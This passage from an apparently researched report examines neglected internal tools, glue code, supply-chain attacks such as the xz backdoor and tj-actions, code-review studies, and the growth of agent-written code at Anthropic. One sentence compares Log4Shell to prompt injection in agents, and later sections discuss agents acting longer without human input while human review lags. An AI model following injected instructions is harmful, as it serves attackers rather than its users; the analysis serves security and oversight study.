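Knight's unused code and Microsoft's test application fit this pattern best, although Microsoft has not said whether anyone was still responsible for the application. The signing key fits less well because Microsoft still had a team running its consumer login system and the key was still active, although it was more than two years past its planned retirement. Twitter's tools hardly fit at all, since support staff used them every day. They were vulnerable because so many people had access to them, and the company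 had repeatedly postponed restricting that access.

Code review is poorly suited to catching this problem because it usually happens when someone proposes a change, and old code can become more dangerous without changing. Power Peg became dangerous after Knight moved its counter and reused its setting, and the signing key gained access to business email because of changes to other software. Someone reviewing those changes would have needed to know about the old code or key and how the changes might affect it.

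The number of forgotten tools can also grow quickly. Suppose a team creates 100 small tools a year, and each needs access to company data for a month. If the team removes the access on time, about eight tools have it at any moment. If it never does, 500 tools have access after five years, and all but about eight no longer need it. Careful review of each new tool would reduce the number of flaws in those 500 tools, but not the number of tools that keep access.

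With an expiry date, someone would have to act to keep the access rather than to remove it. But expiry dates can also cause failures if a tool that people still need suddenly stops working. Microsoft's experience with replacing keys shows how one such failure can lead a company to abandon a useful precaution. It is safer to give each tool an owner and warn them well before its access expires.

### Are internal tools riskier than products?

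These cases can't show that internal tools are riskier than products. They are famous because they went badly wrong, and nobody writes an official report about an unused test account that does no harm. The cases could also understate the risk of internal tools, because customers notice when a product fails, but a company may never disclose the failure of an internal tool.

The cases show how such failures can happen, but not how often. Leftover code on Knight's servers caused an enormous loss, and attackers used Microsoft's test account to get from a neglected system to an important one.

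To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many breaches start in internal tools and how many internal tools there are. If s is the share of breaches that start in internal tools, and q is the share of all software that consists of internal tools, then:

relative risk = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

A result above 1 means that a breach is more likely to start in the average internal tool than in the average product. The table shows the results if 30% of breaches start in internal tools. All the numbers are illustrative.

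| Internal tools as a share of all software | Relative risk of an internal tool |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.11 |

The same 30% of breaches could therefore mean that an internal tool is almost four times as risky as a product, or only about a ninth as risky. Even with a perfect count of breaches, we could not tell which is true without also counting the software.

The best-known breach statistics don't include either number. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. Its executive summary groups breaches by how the attackers got in. They exploited a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, used phishing in 16% and abused login details in 13%. Vulnerabilities overtook stolen login details for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Verizon's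 *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

These categories don't separate internal tools from products. A vulnerability could be in a company's main website or in a forgotten test server. The break-in through Microsoft's test account would count as an abuse of login details, but so would a break-in through a customer's account on a popular shopping site. Knight's loss would not appear among the breaches, because Verizon counts only cases in which data reached someone unauthorised.

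The data also leave out any breach that nobody discovered or reported, because they come from almost a hundred contributors, such as law enforcement agencies, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules can affect comparisons between industries.

Verizon's figures suggest that weaknesses like those at Microsoft are common and often take a long time to fix. Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of companies that provide services or software to other organisations. Only 23% of these companies had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication. Half of the individual problems were gone within a month, which suggests that companies fix many accounts quickly but leave some unprotected. It took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions.

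Organisations are slow to fix even flaws they should know are dangerous. According to Verizon's summary, in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Organisations are unlikely to do better with an old test system that nobody is responsible for, although the summary doesn't include direct evidence of this.

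A year without break-ins is weak evidence that a company's internal tools are low-risk. If a company had 300 tools, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a break-in that year, it would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean year therefore can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 1% per tool, or an average of almost three break-ins a year. The calculation also assumes that the company would notice a break-in, but in 2023 Microsoft learned of one from a customer.

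## Build scripts, small dependencies and other glue code, 2014 to 2025

Glue code also gets little attention, and it often needs wide access to work. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, described how such code builds up. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in software create later.

The learning program in a machine learning system gets the attention, but Sculley and colleagues suggested that it might make up at most 5% of the code in a mature system, with glue code making up the rest. Engineers often use general-purpose learning packages, which require a lot of glue code to get data in and predictions out. This code comes to depend on the quirks of one package, which can make it impractical to try another.

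A *pipeline jungle* is a tangle of glue code that prepares data. It develops as engineers add data sources one at a time, which leads to more and more steps that collect, combine and sample data, often saving files along the way. Errors are hard to find, and testing often means running the whole chain.

*Dead experimental codepaths* are code left over from testing new methods inside the live program. Each experiment takes little work because the surrounding code stays the same, but engineers often leave the losing versions in place. Ten leftover on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone is likely to test. Sculley and colleagues gave Knight Capital's loss as an example, although the old code involved, Power Peg, was a retired feature rather than an experiment.

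They recommended putting a common interface around each package and regularly deleting unused branches. They based their account on experience at Google and gave no data for the 5% figure. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) applies the same terms to systems made of AI agents, in which an obsolete agent can stay in the production pipeline and occasionally run.

### Why glue code has such wide reach

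Sculley and colleagues worried mainly about maintenance costs, but glue code can also be a security problem because of what it can access. A build script turns source code into a finished program, and a deployment script installs that program on servers. On GitHub, teams can automate both with a workflow that runs whenever someone changes the code. Workflows often use actions, which are small, ready-made helpers written by outsiders.

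A workflow that publishes a program needs credentials, such as a password for the company's cloud servers, and an action with a trivial job may be able to read them too. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) cites GitHub's warning that a compromised action can access the secrets available to the workflow. If the workflow has broad default permissions, a compromised step may also be able to change the repository, according to *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026).

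Build scripts run before the product does, so the product's own defences, such as login checks, don't apply to them. An attacker who can alter the program during the build can leave those checks out. Small libraries run inside the product, usually with the same access as the program around them, so a library that only writes log messages may be able to read the customer database.

Scripts that set up servers can also contain passwords. Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019), in *The Seven Sins*, read 1,726 such scripts and identified seven patterns that suggest a security weakness, including passwords or keys written into the script, empty passwords, administrator rights by default and unencrypted web connections. They then built a scanner to look for these patterns in 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories.

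The scanner found 21,201 instances, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. Hard-coded secrets stayed in the scripts for a median of 20 months, and one lasted 98 months. A pattern is not always a real weakness, so the researchers reported 1,000 randomly chosen instances to the developers. The developers responded to 212 and agreed to fix 148. The other 788 went unanswered, perhaps because the developers saw no problem or because nobody was maintaining the scripts.

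### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that Debian had accidentally weakened in 2006. It came from an optional feature called Heartbeat, which lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) explains that the feature was meant for a type of connection that ordinary websites don't use. OpenSSL still turned it on by default, and website operators could turn it off only by rebuilding the library.

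In a Heartbeat exchange, one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If the stated length was greater than the actual length, the server filled the rest of its reply with up to 64 kilobytes from its own memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, said that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it also failed to notice the missing check (The Register, *OpenSSL Heartbleed*, 2014). This ordinary review missed a flaw that Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have uncovered.

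Released versions of OpenSSL contained the flaw from March 2012 to April 2014. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently less than two weeks later, so it was probably not very hard to find once experts looked in the right place.

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites. Traffic recorded at four sites showed no sign of attacks before the public announcement, but attempts began within a day of the announcement. Almost two months later, 3% of the popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable. When the researchers emailed the operators of vulnerable servers, the rate of patching rose by 47%. Many of the operators who replied had already meant to fix the flaw but had missed some servers.

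OpenSSL had a core team of four volunteers and about 430,000 lines of code. At Panko's recommended inspection rate of 100 lines an hour, one person would need just over two working years to read it all. Large companies that depended on OpenSSL could easily have paid for that, although the person might still have missed the flaw.

### Log4Shell, 2021

Java programs often use a free library, Log4j, to record what they are doing. In July 2013 a user submitted code for a convenience feature that would let Log4j look up information in other systems. The volunteers who maintained Log4j reviewed and accepted it the next day, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

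The feature also worked on text inside log messages, and programs often log text that strangers type. So an attacker could submit text that made Log4j fetch code from another computer and run it. Prompt injection exploits a similar weakness in agents.

The flaw had existed for more than eight years when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it on November 24, 2021. Details became public on December 9, a day before the official fix. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

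Developers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages. Nobody had a list of everyone who used it, so many organisations had to search their own systems for copies. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of work for one person.

By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure. It found that attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts expected, but warned that many organisations did not collect data on such attacks. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites research showing that exploitation continued into 2025.

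The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security risks of the lookup feature could have found the flaw in 2013. The volunteers did not have the resources for such a review. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw. The lookup code worked, and the danger came from combining it with untrusted text. A reviewer checking only whether the feature worked could easily overlook that danger.

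### The xz backdoor, 2024

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidents, but the xz backdoor, a hidden way into a system, was deliberate. It was a supply chain attack, which *Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery".

xz is a free tool for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly.

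According to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), Jia Tan did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, including translations, automated tests and the build system. An overstretched maintainer would be glad to hand over such useful work, and doing it helped the attacker gain trust and control.

In February 2024 Jia Tan hid the backdoor in compressed test files, which reviewers were unlikely to examine carefully. The build script that activated it appeared only in the release package, not in the shared repository. Release packages for this kind of software often contain extra build files, so the script did not look suspicious. Collin was still a maintainer, but there is no sign that he or anyone else examined the hidden code before its release.

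The target was OpenSSH, a program that controls remote logins to servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but several versions of Linux, including Debian, had modified it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. The systemd library they used for this loaded xz's compression library. This small piece of glue code meant that a flaw in a compression tool could let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

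Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer working on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor because remote logins were using too much processing power. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz, compared with 0.3 seconds before. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, the tool whose warnings had led to Debian's mistake in 2006. Developers at the software company Red Hat had noticed similar errors weeks earlier, and Jia Tan had responded with a supposed fix.

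The backdoor became public on March 29, about five weeks after its first release. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux, including a Fedora beta. It could have spread much further, since nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on the affected library, according to research cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*.

An unrelated clean-up might have stopped the attack. On February 29 a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz's library, as part of a series of changes to remove unnecessary dependencies. The systemd team merged the change on March 5, but it had not yet reached the affected versions of Linux.

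### The tj-actions compromise, 2025

The GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change affects, so that a workflow can run only the relevant tests, for example. In March 2025 attackers altered the action so that it copied passwords and keys from the workflow's memory into the workflow's log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists cloud access keys and GitHub access tokens among the secrets at risk.

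Workflows usually specify the version of an action by its tag, a label such as "v39". The attackers moved existing tags to point to their own code. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026) found 346 moved tags in one copy of the project. Teams using the action had no change to review, because their own files still listed the same version. Even a team that had read the code for v39 would run different code after the tag moved.

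The attack probably passed through several small tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* reported that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had traced it to a November 2024 break-in at SpotBugs, an open-source project that makes a bug-finding tool. From there the attackers reached reviewdog, another set of actions, which probably gave them a way into tj-actions. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, the researchers' own analysis, found that the first target was the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The attackers got no useful secrets from Coinbase and apparently then widened the attack.

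The widespread attack lasted about a day. The security company StepSecurity noticed it on March 14 when its monitoring software detected a connection to an unexpected internet address, according to Security Affairs. The attack affected more than 23,000 repositories, according to GitHub's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025).

Far fewer than 23,000 repositories seem to have leaked secrets. The security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. GitGuardian, another security company, counted workflow runs instead and found signs of exploitation in 276 of 1,104. SC Media had reported that all 23,000 repositories leaked secrets, which is very unlikely given these counts.

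About 89% of the repositories Endor Labs found did not run the action during the attack. Many more would probably have run it if the attack had lasted a week.

### Which precautions would have stopped them?

Organisations have tried several ways to make shared code safer. The table estimates how well four of them would have worked in each case.

| | Two-person approval | Pinned versions | Signed builds | Funding for maintainers |
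|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Log4Shell | No | No | No | Possibly |
| xz | Probably not | Only by delaying the update | Only with a check against the repository | Possibly |
| tj-actions | Only if it covered version tags | Yes, with a commit hash | Probably not | Unclear |

**Two-person approval** means that nobody can change the code alone. Someone other than the author had already approved the code behind Heartbleed and Log4Shell. With xz, the test files would have needed Collin's approval, but he would have seen only compressed data. The build script was outside the repository, so he would have seen it only if the rule also covered release packages. The tj-actions attackers could move tags without approval, so a rule covering only pull requests would not have stopped them.

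**Pinning** means choosing an exact version of a dependency so that it doesn't change without the user's knowledge. A tag is not enough, because someone can move it to different code. A commit hash is a long identifier calculated from the code and its history, so altered code has a different hash. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* notes that GitHub describes pinning to a full hash as the only way to ensure an action doesn't change. Workflows that had pinned tj-actions to a safe hash kept running the safe code, but only about 30% of the uses that GitGuardian examined were pinned this way.

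Pinning can also keep a known flaw in place. Users needed to update quickly once fixes for Heartbleed and Log4Shell were available, but a user who waited six weeks before installing each new version of xz would have avoided its backdoor. Waiting would have worked only because someone else installed the backdoored version sooner and noticed the slow logins. If everyone had waited, the backdoor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

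**Signed builds** let users check who published a piece of software. This doesn't help when the publisher makes a mistake, as with Heartbleed and Log4Shell, or when the publisher is the attacker. Anthony Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, noted that the xz attacker clearly had access to the signing key.

A stricter approach also checks how the publisher made the software. In 2021 Google proposed a standard for this called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three levels for builds. At level 1, each package comes with a record of how it was built. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also makes the record very hard to forge, even for the people whose software it is building.

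If xz's users had required packages built by such a service directly from the repository, those packages would have lacked the extra build script and this version of the backdoor would not have worked. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund privately reported the backdoor. But Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository instead. Someone might have noticed it there, but the build service would still have included it in the package. SLSA's 2021 draft required two-person review at its highest level, but version 1.0 covered only the build.

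Funding might have helped with the first three cases by paying for expert reviews of OpenSSL and Log4j, and for another trusted maintainer to help Collin. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began to fund OpenSSL and other important projects through the Linux Foundation, but Log4j still relied on volunteers in 2021, as did xz in 2024. Money tends to go to projects that people already know are important, and few people had heard of xz before the attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board said that the volunteers needed security expertise as well as sustained funding.

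Removing unnecessary features and access might have helped more than any of these precautions. Most websites did not need Heartbeat, and many programs that used Log4j probably did not need its lookup feature. OpenSSH could have reported to systemd without loading a compression library. A workflow step that lists changed files doesn't need the keys for publishing software, and a team can run it separately from the steps that do. After the attack, the tj-actions project revoked the compromised access token and limited its own permissions to those it needed, according to SC Media.

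Such changes take work and can break things, but they don't depend on a reviewer spotting the flaw. If OpenSSL had left Heartbeat off by default, the length check would still have been missing, but the flaw would have exposed only servers whose operators had turned the feature on.

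## What studies of code review found before agents, 2013 to 2023

Reviewers missed the flaws behind Heartbleed and Log4Shell, but two cases can't show how often that happens or how much worse the code would have been without review. Between 2013 and 2023, several groups of researchers tried to measure what reviewers catch and which code they discuss least. They all studied code that people wrote.

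Most of the reviews were quick and informal, unlike the inspections IBM introduced in the 1970s, in which a group met to go through code line by line.

### What reviewers at Microsoft talked about

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft employees review code and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In the survey, 44% of each group said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects.

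The researchers also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 78 (14%) were about defects, and most of those involved small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five were about security. The largest group (29%) suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read or deleting unused parts. The next largest was questions and answers about what the change did and why.

These counts don't measure what share of defects the reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many there were to find. One comment about a serious defect can also be worth more than 50 about formatting. But the interviews are consistent with the counts. One senior developer reported seeing quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

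Reviewers found that understanding the change was the hardest part of review. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. Unfamiliarity is a particular problem for small tools, because if only the author understands a tool, any reviewer will be new to it.

### Review and later defects in Qt, VTK and ITK

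*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) studied what happens when changes skip review. It covered four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications; VTK, which produces 3D graphics; and ITK, which analyses images. For each component (a folder of code), the researchers calculated the share of changes that had a recorded review, then counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release.

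The researchers used a statistical model to allow for other differences between components, such as size, earlier defects and the number of authors. Components with less review had significantly more defects in two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK 5.10.0. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted two defects in a typical component if fewer than 6% of its changes were reviewed, and none if nearly all were. The researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so "two" could mean anything above one and up to two.

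How people reviewed the code also mattered. Among components whose changes all had a recorded review, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. The model's largest estimate for these components was five extra defects, in Qt 5.0.0 components where at least 84% of the changes had no approval except their author's. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to quality.

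The raw figures show why the researchers needed a model. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Release | Components with defects, if all changes had a review | Components with defects, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 18% (222 of 1,201) | 23% (32 of 138) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 11% (131 of 1,175) | 35% (56 of 162) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 13% (1 of 8) | 9% (14 of 162) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 16% (20 of 125) | 4% (4 of 93) |

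Despite the large gap in Qt 5.1.0, review coverage was no longer significant once the model controlled for size and the number of occasional contributors. In ITK, the fully reviewed components did worse than the other 93. Only eight of the 352 changes in that release lacked a review, so many of those 93 components may not have changed, which would have given them little chance to acquire new defects.

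Even a good statistical model can't prove that skipping review caused the defects. A team that doesn't review a component may also test it less or give it to less experienced people. QtSerialPort, a part of Qt with many defects, is an example. It began as an experiment and ended up in an official release. No more than 10% of the changes to any of its nine components were reviewed. Developers had built many of its main features in an "incubation area" with lax reviewing rules, and they had started before Qt adopted its review tool. The code may have had more defects because so little of it was reviewed, because it was new, or both.

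The study also treated all defects as equally severe, and it covered only projects that took review seriously. The researchers had to drop Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review.

### Tests and build files

Reviewers also pay more attention to some files than to others within the same change. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) compared test files, which check that a program works, with production files, which make up the program itself, across more than 300,000 reviews from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) did the same for build files, such as build scripts, using 502,931 changes from Qt and Eclipse.

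| Share of files that received a comment | Changed together | Changed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | 29% | 48% |
| Production files (Spadini and colleagues) | 43% | 44% |
| Build files | 7% | 6% |
| Production files (Nejati and colleagues) | 14% | 17% |

The percentages for test files are much higher partly because Spadini and colleagues excluded reviews without comments, so only the gaps within each study can be compared. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to say.

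Test files received fewer comments than production files when the two were reviewed together, but slightly more when reviewed separately. This suggests that reviewers can review tests well but put them second when time is short. Build files received fewer comments in both situations, which suggests that reviewers lack knowledge as well as time. Seven of the nine developers whom Nejati and colleagues interviewed blamed a lack of expertise in build systems.

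Incentives also affect how developers review tests. One developer told Spadini and colleagues that his manager would call him about a bug in production but not about a bug in a test. Others said they sometimes didn't open the test files because it was enough to see that the author had included some.

A file's position on the screen also seems to affect how much attention it gets, even though position is a poor indicator of the harm the file could do. Bacchelli (2022) describes a study in which more than half of reviews began with the first file shown, and reviewers often went on to the next one.

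Nejati and colleagues classified about 30% of a sample of 500 review comments on build files as about defects, compared with 14% of the comments at Microsoft. Reviewers may be missing many other defects in build files, or they may comment only when something is clearly wrong. The researchers could not tell which, because they studied the comments and not the defects that remained.

### Do reviewers notice security flaws?

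Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting the flaws themselves, as in Panko's spreadsheet experiments. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security to them.

Each participant received one of two versions. In one, an attacker could type text that the program would run as part of a database command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the best known in security. In the other, the program failed to reject a negative number that would give the user an unfair benefit. Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed the second.

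The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven more found the other flaw. Sixty participants, or 41%, missed the flaw both times. Some of them had not been paying attention to security, but others did not know enough to recognise the problem.

A second experiment tested whether it helps to ask for a security review from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code that registered users for an online service. The code had two flaws. It could write a user's unencrypted password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

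| | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security flaws (41 people) | 46% | 61% |

A single instruction made a large difference. The other participants received a security checklist in addition to the instruction, but the checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers limited it to items relevant to this code.

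The only participant who found the password in the log without being prompted worked at a bank that warned its staff about this mistake. Others said they had concentrated on the code's structure or readability. One participant who missed the outdated method had assumed there would be a separate security assessment, but a small internal tool may not get one.

These results may not apply directly to everyday work. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and most people who opened the link to the second experiment never finished it. Colleagues might do better if they know the code, or worse if they are busy. Each participant also reviewed only one change, so the experiment didn't test whether the instruction would still work after a reviewer had seen it on 500 changes.

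Studies of real projects disagree about how much review improves security. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded that review reduces security bugs. They also cite results from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, that contradicted earlier findings that more reviews and reviewers help. Another study found that only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws, close to the five in 570 at Microsoft.

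### How the two gaps combine

Peripheral code, meaning tests, build files, experiments and other code around the main product, seems to get less review. Ordinary review also misses many security flaws. A reviewer catches a flaw only if the change gets a review and the reviewer then notices the problem, so the two chances multiply:

chance of catching a flaw = share of changes reviewed × chance that a reviewer notices the flaw

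The next table shows how many of 100 flaws reviewers would catch. It uses the detection rates for the outdated password method, and the shares of changes reviewed are illustrative.

| Share of changes reviewed | No mention of security (21%) | Asked to look for security flaws (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 18 |
| 90% | 19 | 55 |

Reviewing three times as many changes helps about as much as asking reviewers to look for security flaws. A team needs to do both to catch more than half of the flaws. When the flaw is a password in the log, reviewing 90% of changes would catch only about three in 100 if reviewers weren't asked to look for security flaws. Boehm and Basili's median catch rate of around 60% for defects of all kinds is therefore probably too high for security flaws in an ordinary review.

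The size of the first gap is uncertain because Spadini, Nejati and their colleagues measured comments on files that had at least one reviewer. They found less discussion of peripheral code but did not establish that a smaller share of its changes was reviewed. QtSerialPort is the clearest example of code that mostly went without review. None of these studies looked at dashboards, throwaway scripts or other small internal tools, which may get even less attention.

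### When light review makes sense

Light review of peripheral code may still be a good use of scarce time. Open-source developers in a 2013 survey spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on review, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025). Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deeper kind, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers. The Microsoft researchers thought review was mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain, and a script that its author will delete next week doesn't need either.

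Suppose that 5% of changes contain a harmful flaw and that a reviewer notices 20% of those flaws. Then one review in 100 prevents harm. If each review takes an hour, reviewing every change is worthwhile only if the average flaw it catches would have done harm equivalent to more than 100 hours of work. If reviewers notice 60% of the flaws, the threshold falls to about 33 hours. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of review. Whether a flaw would do that much harm depends largely on the software's reach.

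Spadini and colleagues argue that test files deserve as much care as production files because, in their data, whether a file was test or production code was the least useful of nine factors for predicting defects. But even if both kinds of file are equally likely to contain defects, those defects may not do equal harm. A faulty test often just raises a false alarm, although it can also hide a serious bug in the product.

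Build files are a harder case because mistakes in them can affect the whole program. One developer told Nejati and colleagues that reading these files was inefficient and it was better to see whether the build worked. Running the build catches mistakes that stop it, but a build can succeed and still produce an unsafe program, as happened with the xz backdoor. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that automated checks rarely cover build files, so human review remains the main way to find faults in them.

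Eight of the nine developers said that specialists always review significant changes to build files. Some said that the people who maintain the surrounding code handle minor changes. This is a sensible way to use a few experts' time if someone can tell which changes are minor. Even a small change can have serious effects, as when a Debian maintainer broke OpenSSL's random number generator in 2006 by removing two lines.

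## How much low-priority work agents do and who reads it, 2025 to 2026

Coding agents have made small changes much faster to write, but people still take about as long to read them as before. The most detailed figures on how much low-priority work agents do come from one company, Anthropic. The best figures on who reviews agents' changes come from public GitHub projects, and they don't show how much anyone wanted each change. Any conclusion about how people review low-priority agent work has to combine the two sets of figures.

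### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

Anthropic's data, collected in August 2025, came from a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. The 27% of Claude-assisted work that staff would not otherwise have done included tests, documentation, experiments and "scaling projects" as well as dashboards and papercuts. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 16% of their work was extra work of this kind. The true share would be higher if the heaviest users of Claude also did the most extra work.

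In the transcripts, papercut fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks, including some larger jobs such as building tools for charting performance. This is compatible with the 27% figure because it covers only one kind of work, whereas the 27% is people's own estimate of everything they would have skipped. Neither figure measures how much code resulted or what that code could access.

Staff preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or boring, or where code quality didn't matter much. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some took this to mean no checking at all, and others took it to mean light checking.

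People also gave Claude tasks in areas they knew little about, if the tasks seemed simple. Someone who doesn't know an area well may misjudge both how simple a task is and whether Claude did it properly. One security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Employees in non-technical jobs also used Claude Code, mostly to fix errors.

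Claude also took more actions between instructions. Its longest run without human input averaged 21.2 actions per transcript in August 2025, up from 9.8 in February. Over the same period, the average number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

The study has several weaknesses. About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat, and the rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. Respondents were not anonymous and were judging their employer's product. The transcripts show how the mix of tasks changed but not the total amount of work. Anthropic warned that the results probably don't apply to other organisations. It has also since replaced the models its staff were using.

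### How much agents write now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The number of lines still matters for review, because reviewers have to read them.

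By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Some of those scripts and experiments are never merged, so counts of merged code exclude part of the lowest-priority work.

The number of changes has grown even faster. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) describes a chart from the article that shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 is almost seven times the May figure.

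Anthropic doesn't say how many of these changes were low-priority. If 8.6% were papercut fixes, the same share as among Claude Code tasks in 2025, 30,000 merges would include about 2,600 of them. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 430 hours, a full day's work for 54 people. The real share could be much higher or lower, but at any plausible share, a small team couldn't read every minor fix.

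Faster tools have not cleared the backlog either. Anthropic calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite" and says its staff and agents immediately produce more code each time it removes a bottleneck. The time agents save on writing code will therefore not automatically go into reviewing it. According to *When AI builds itself*, human review has already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

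AI probably writes a much smaller share of the code at most companies than at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic put its share at 70% to 90%. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce gave a similar one. A study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions on GitHub in the United States.

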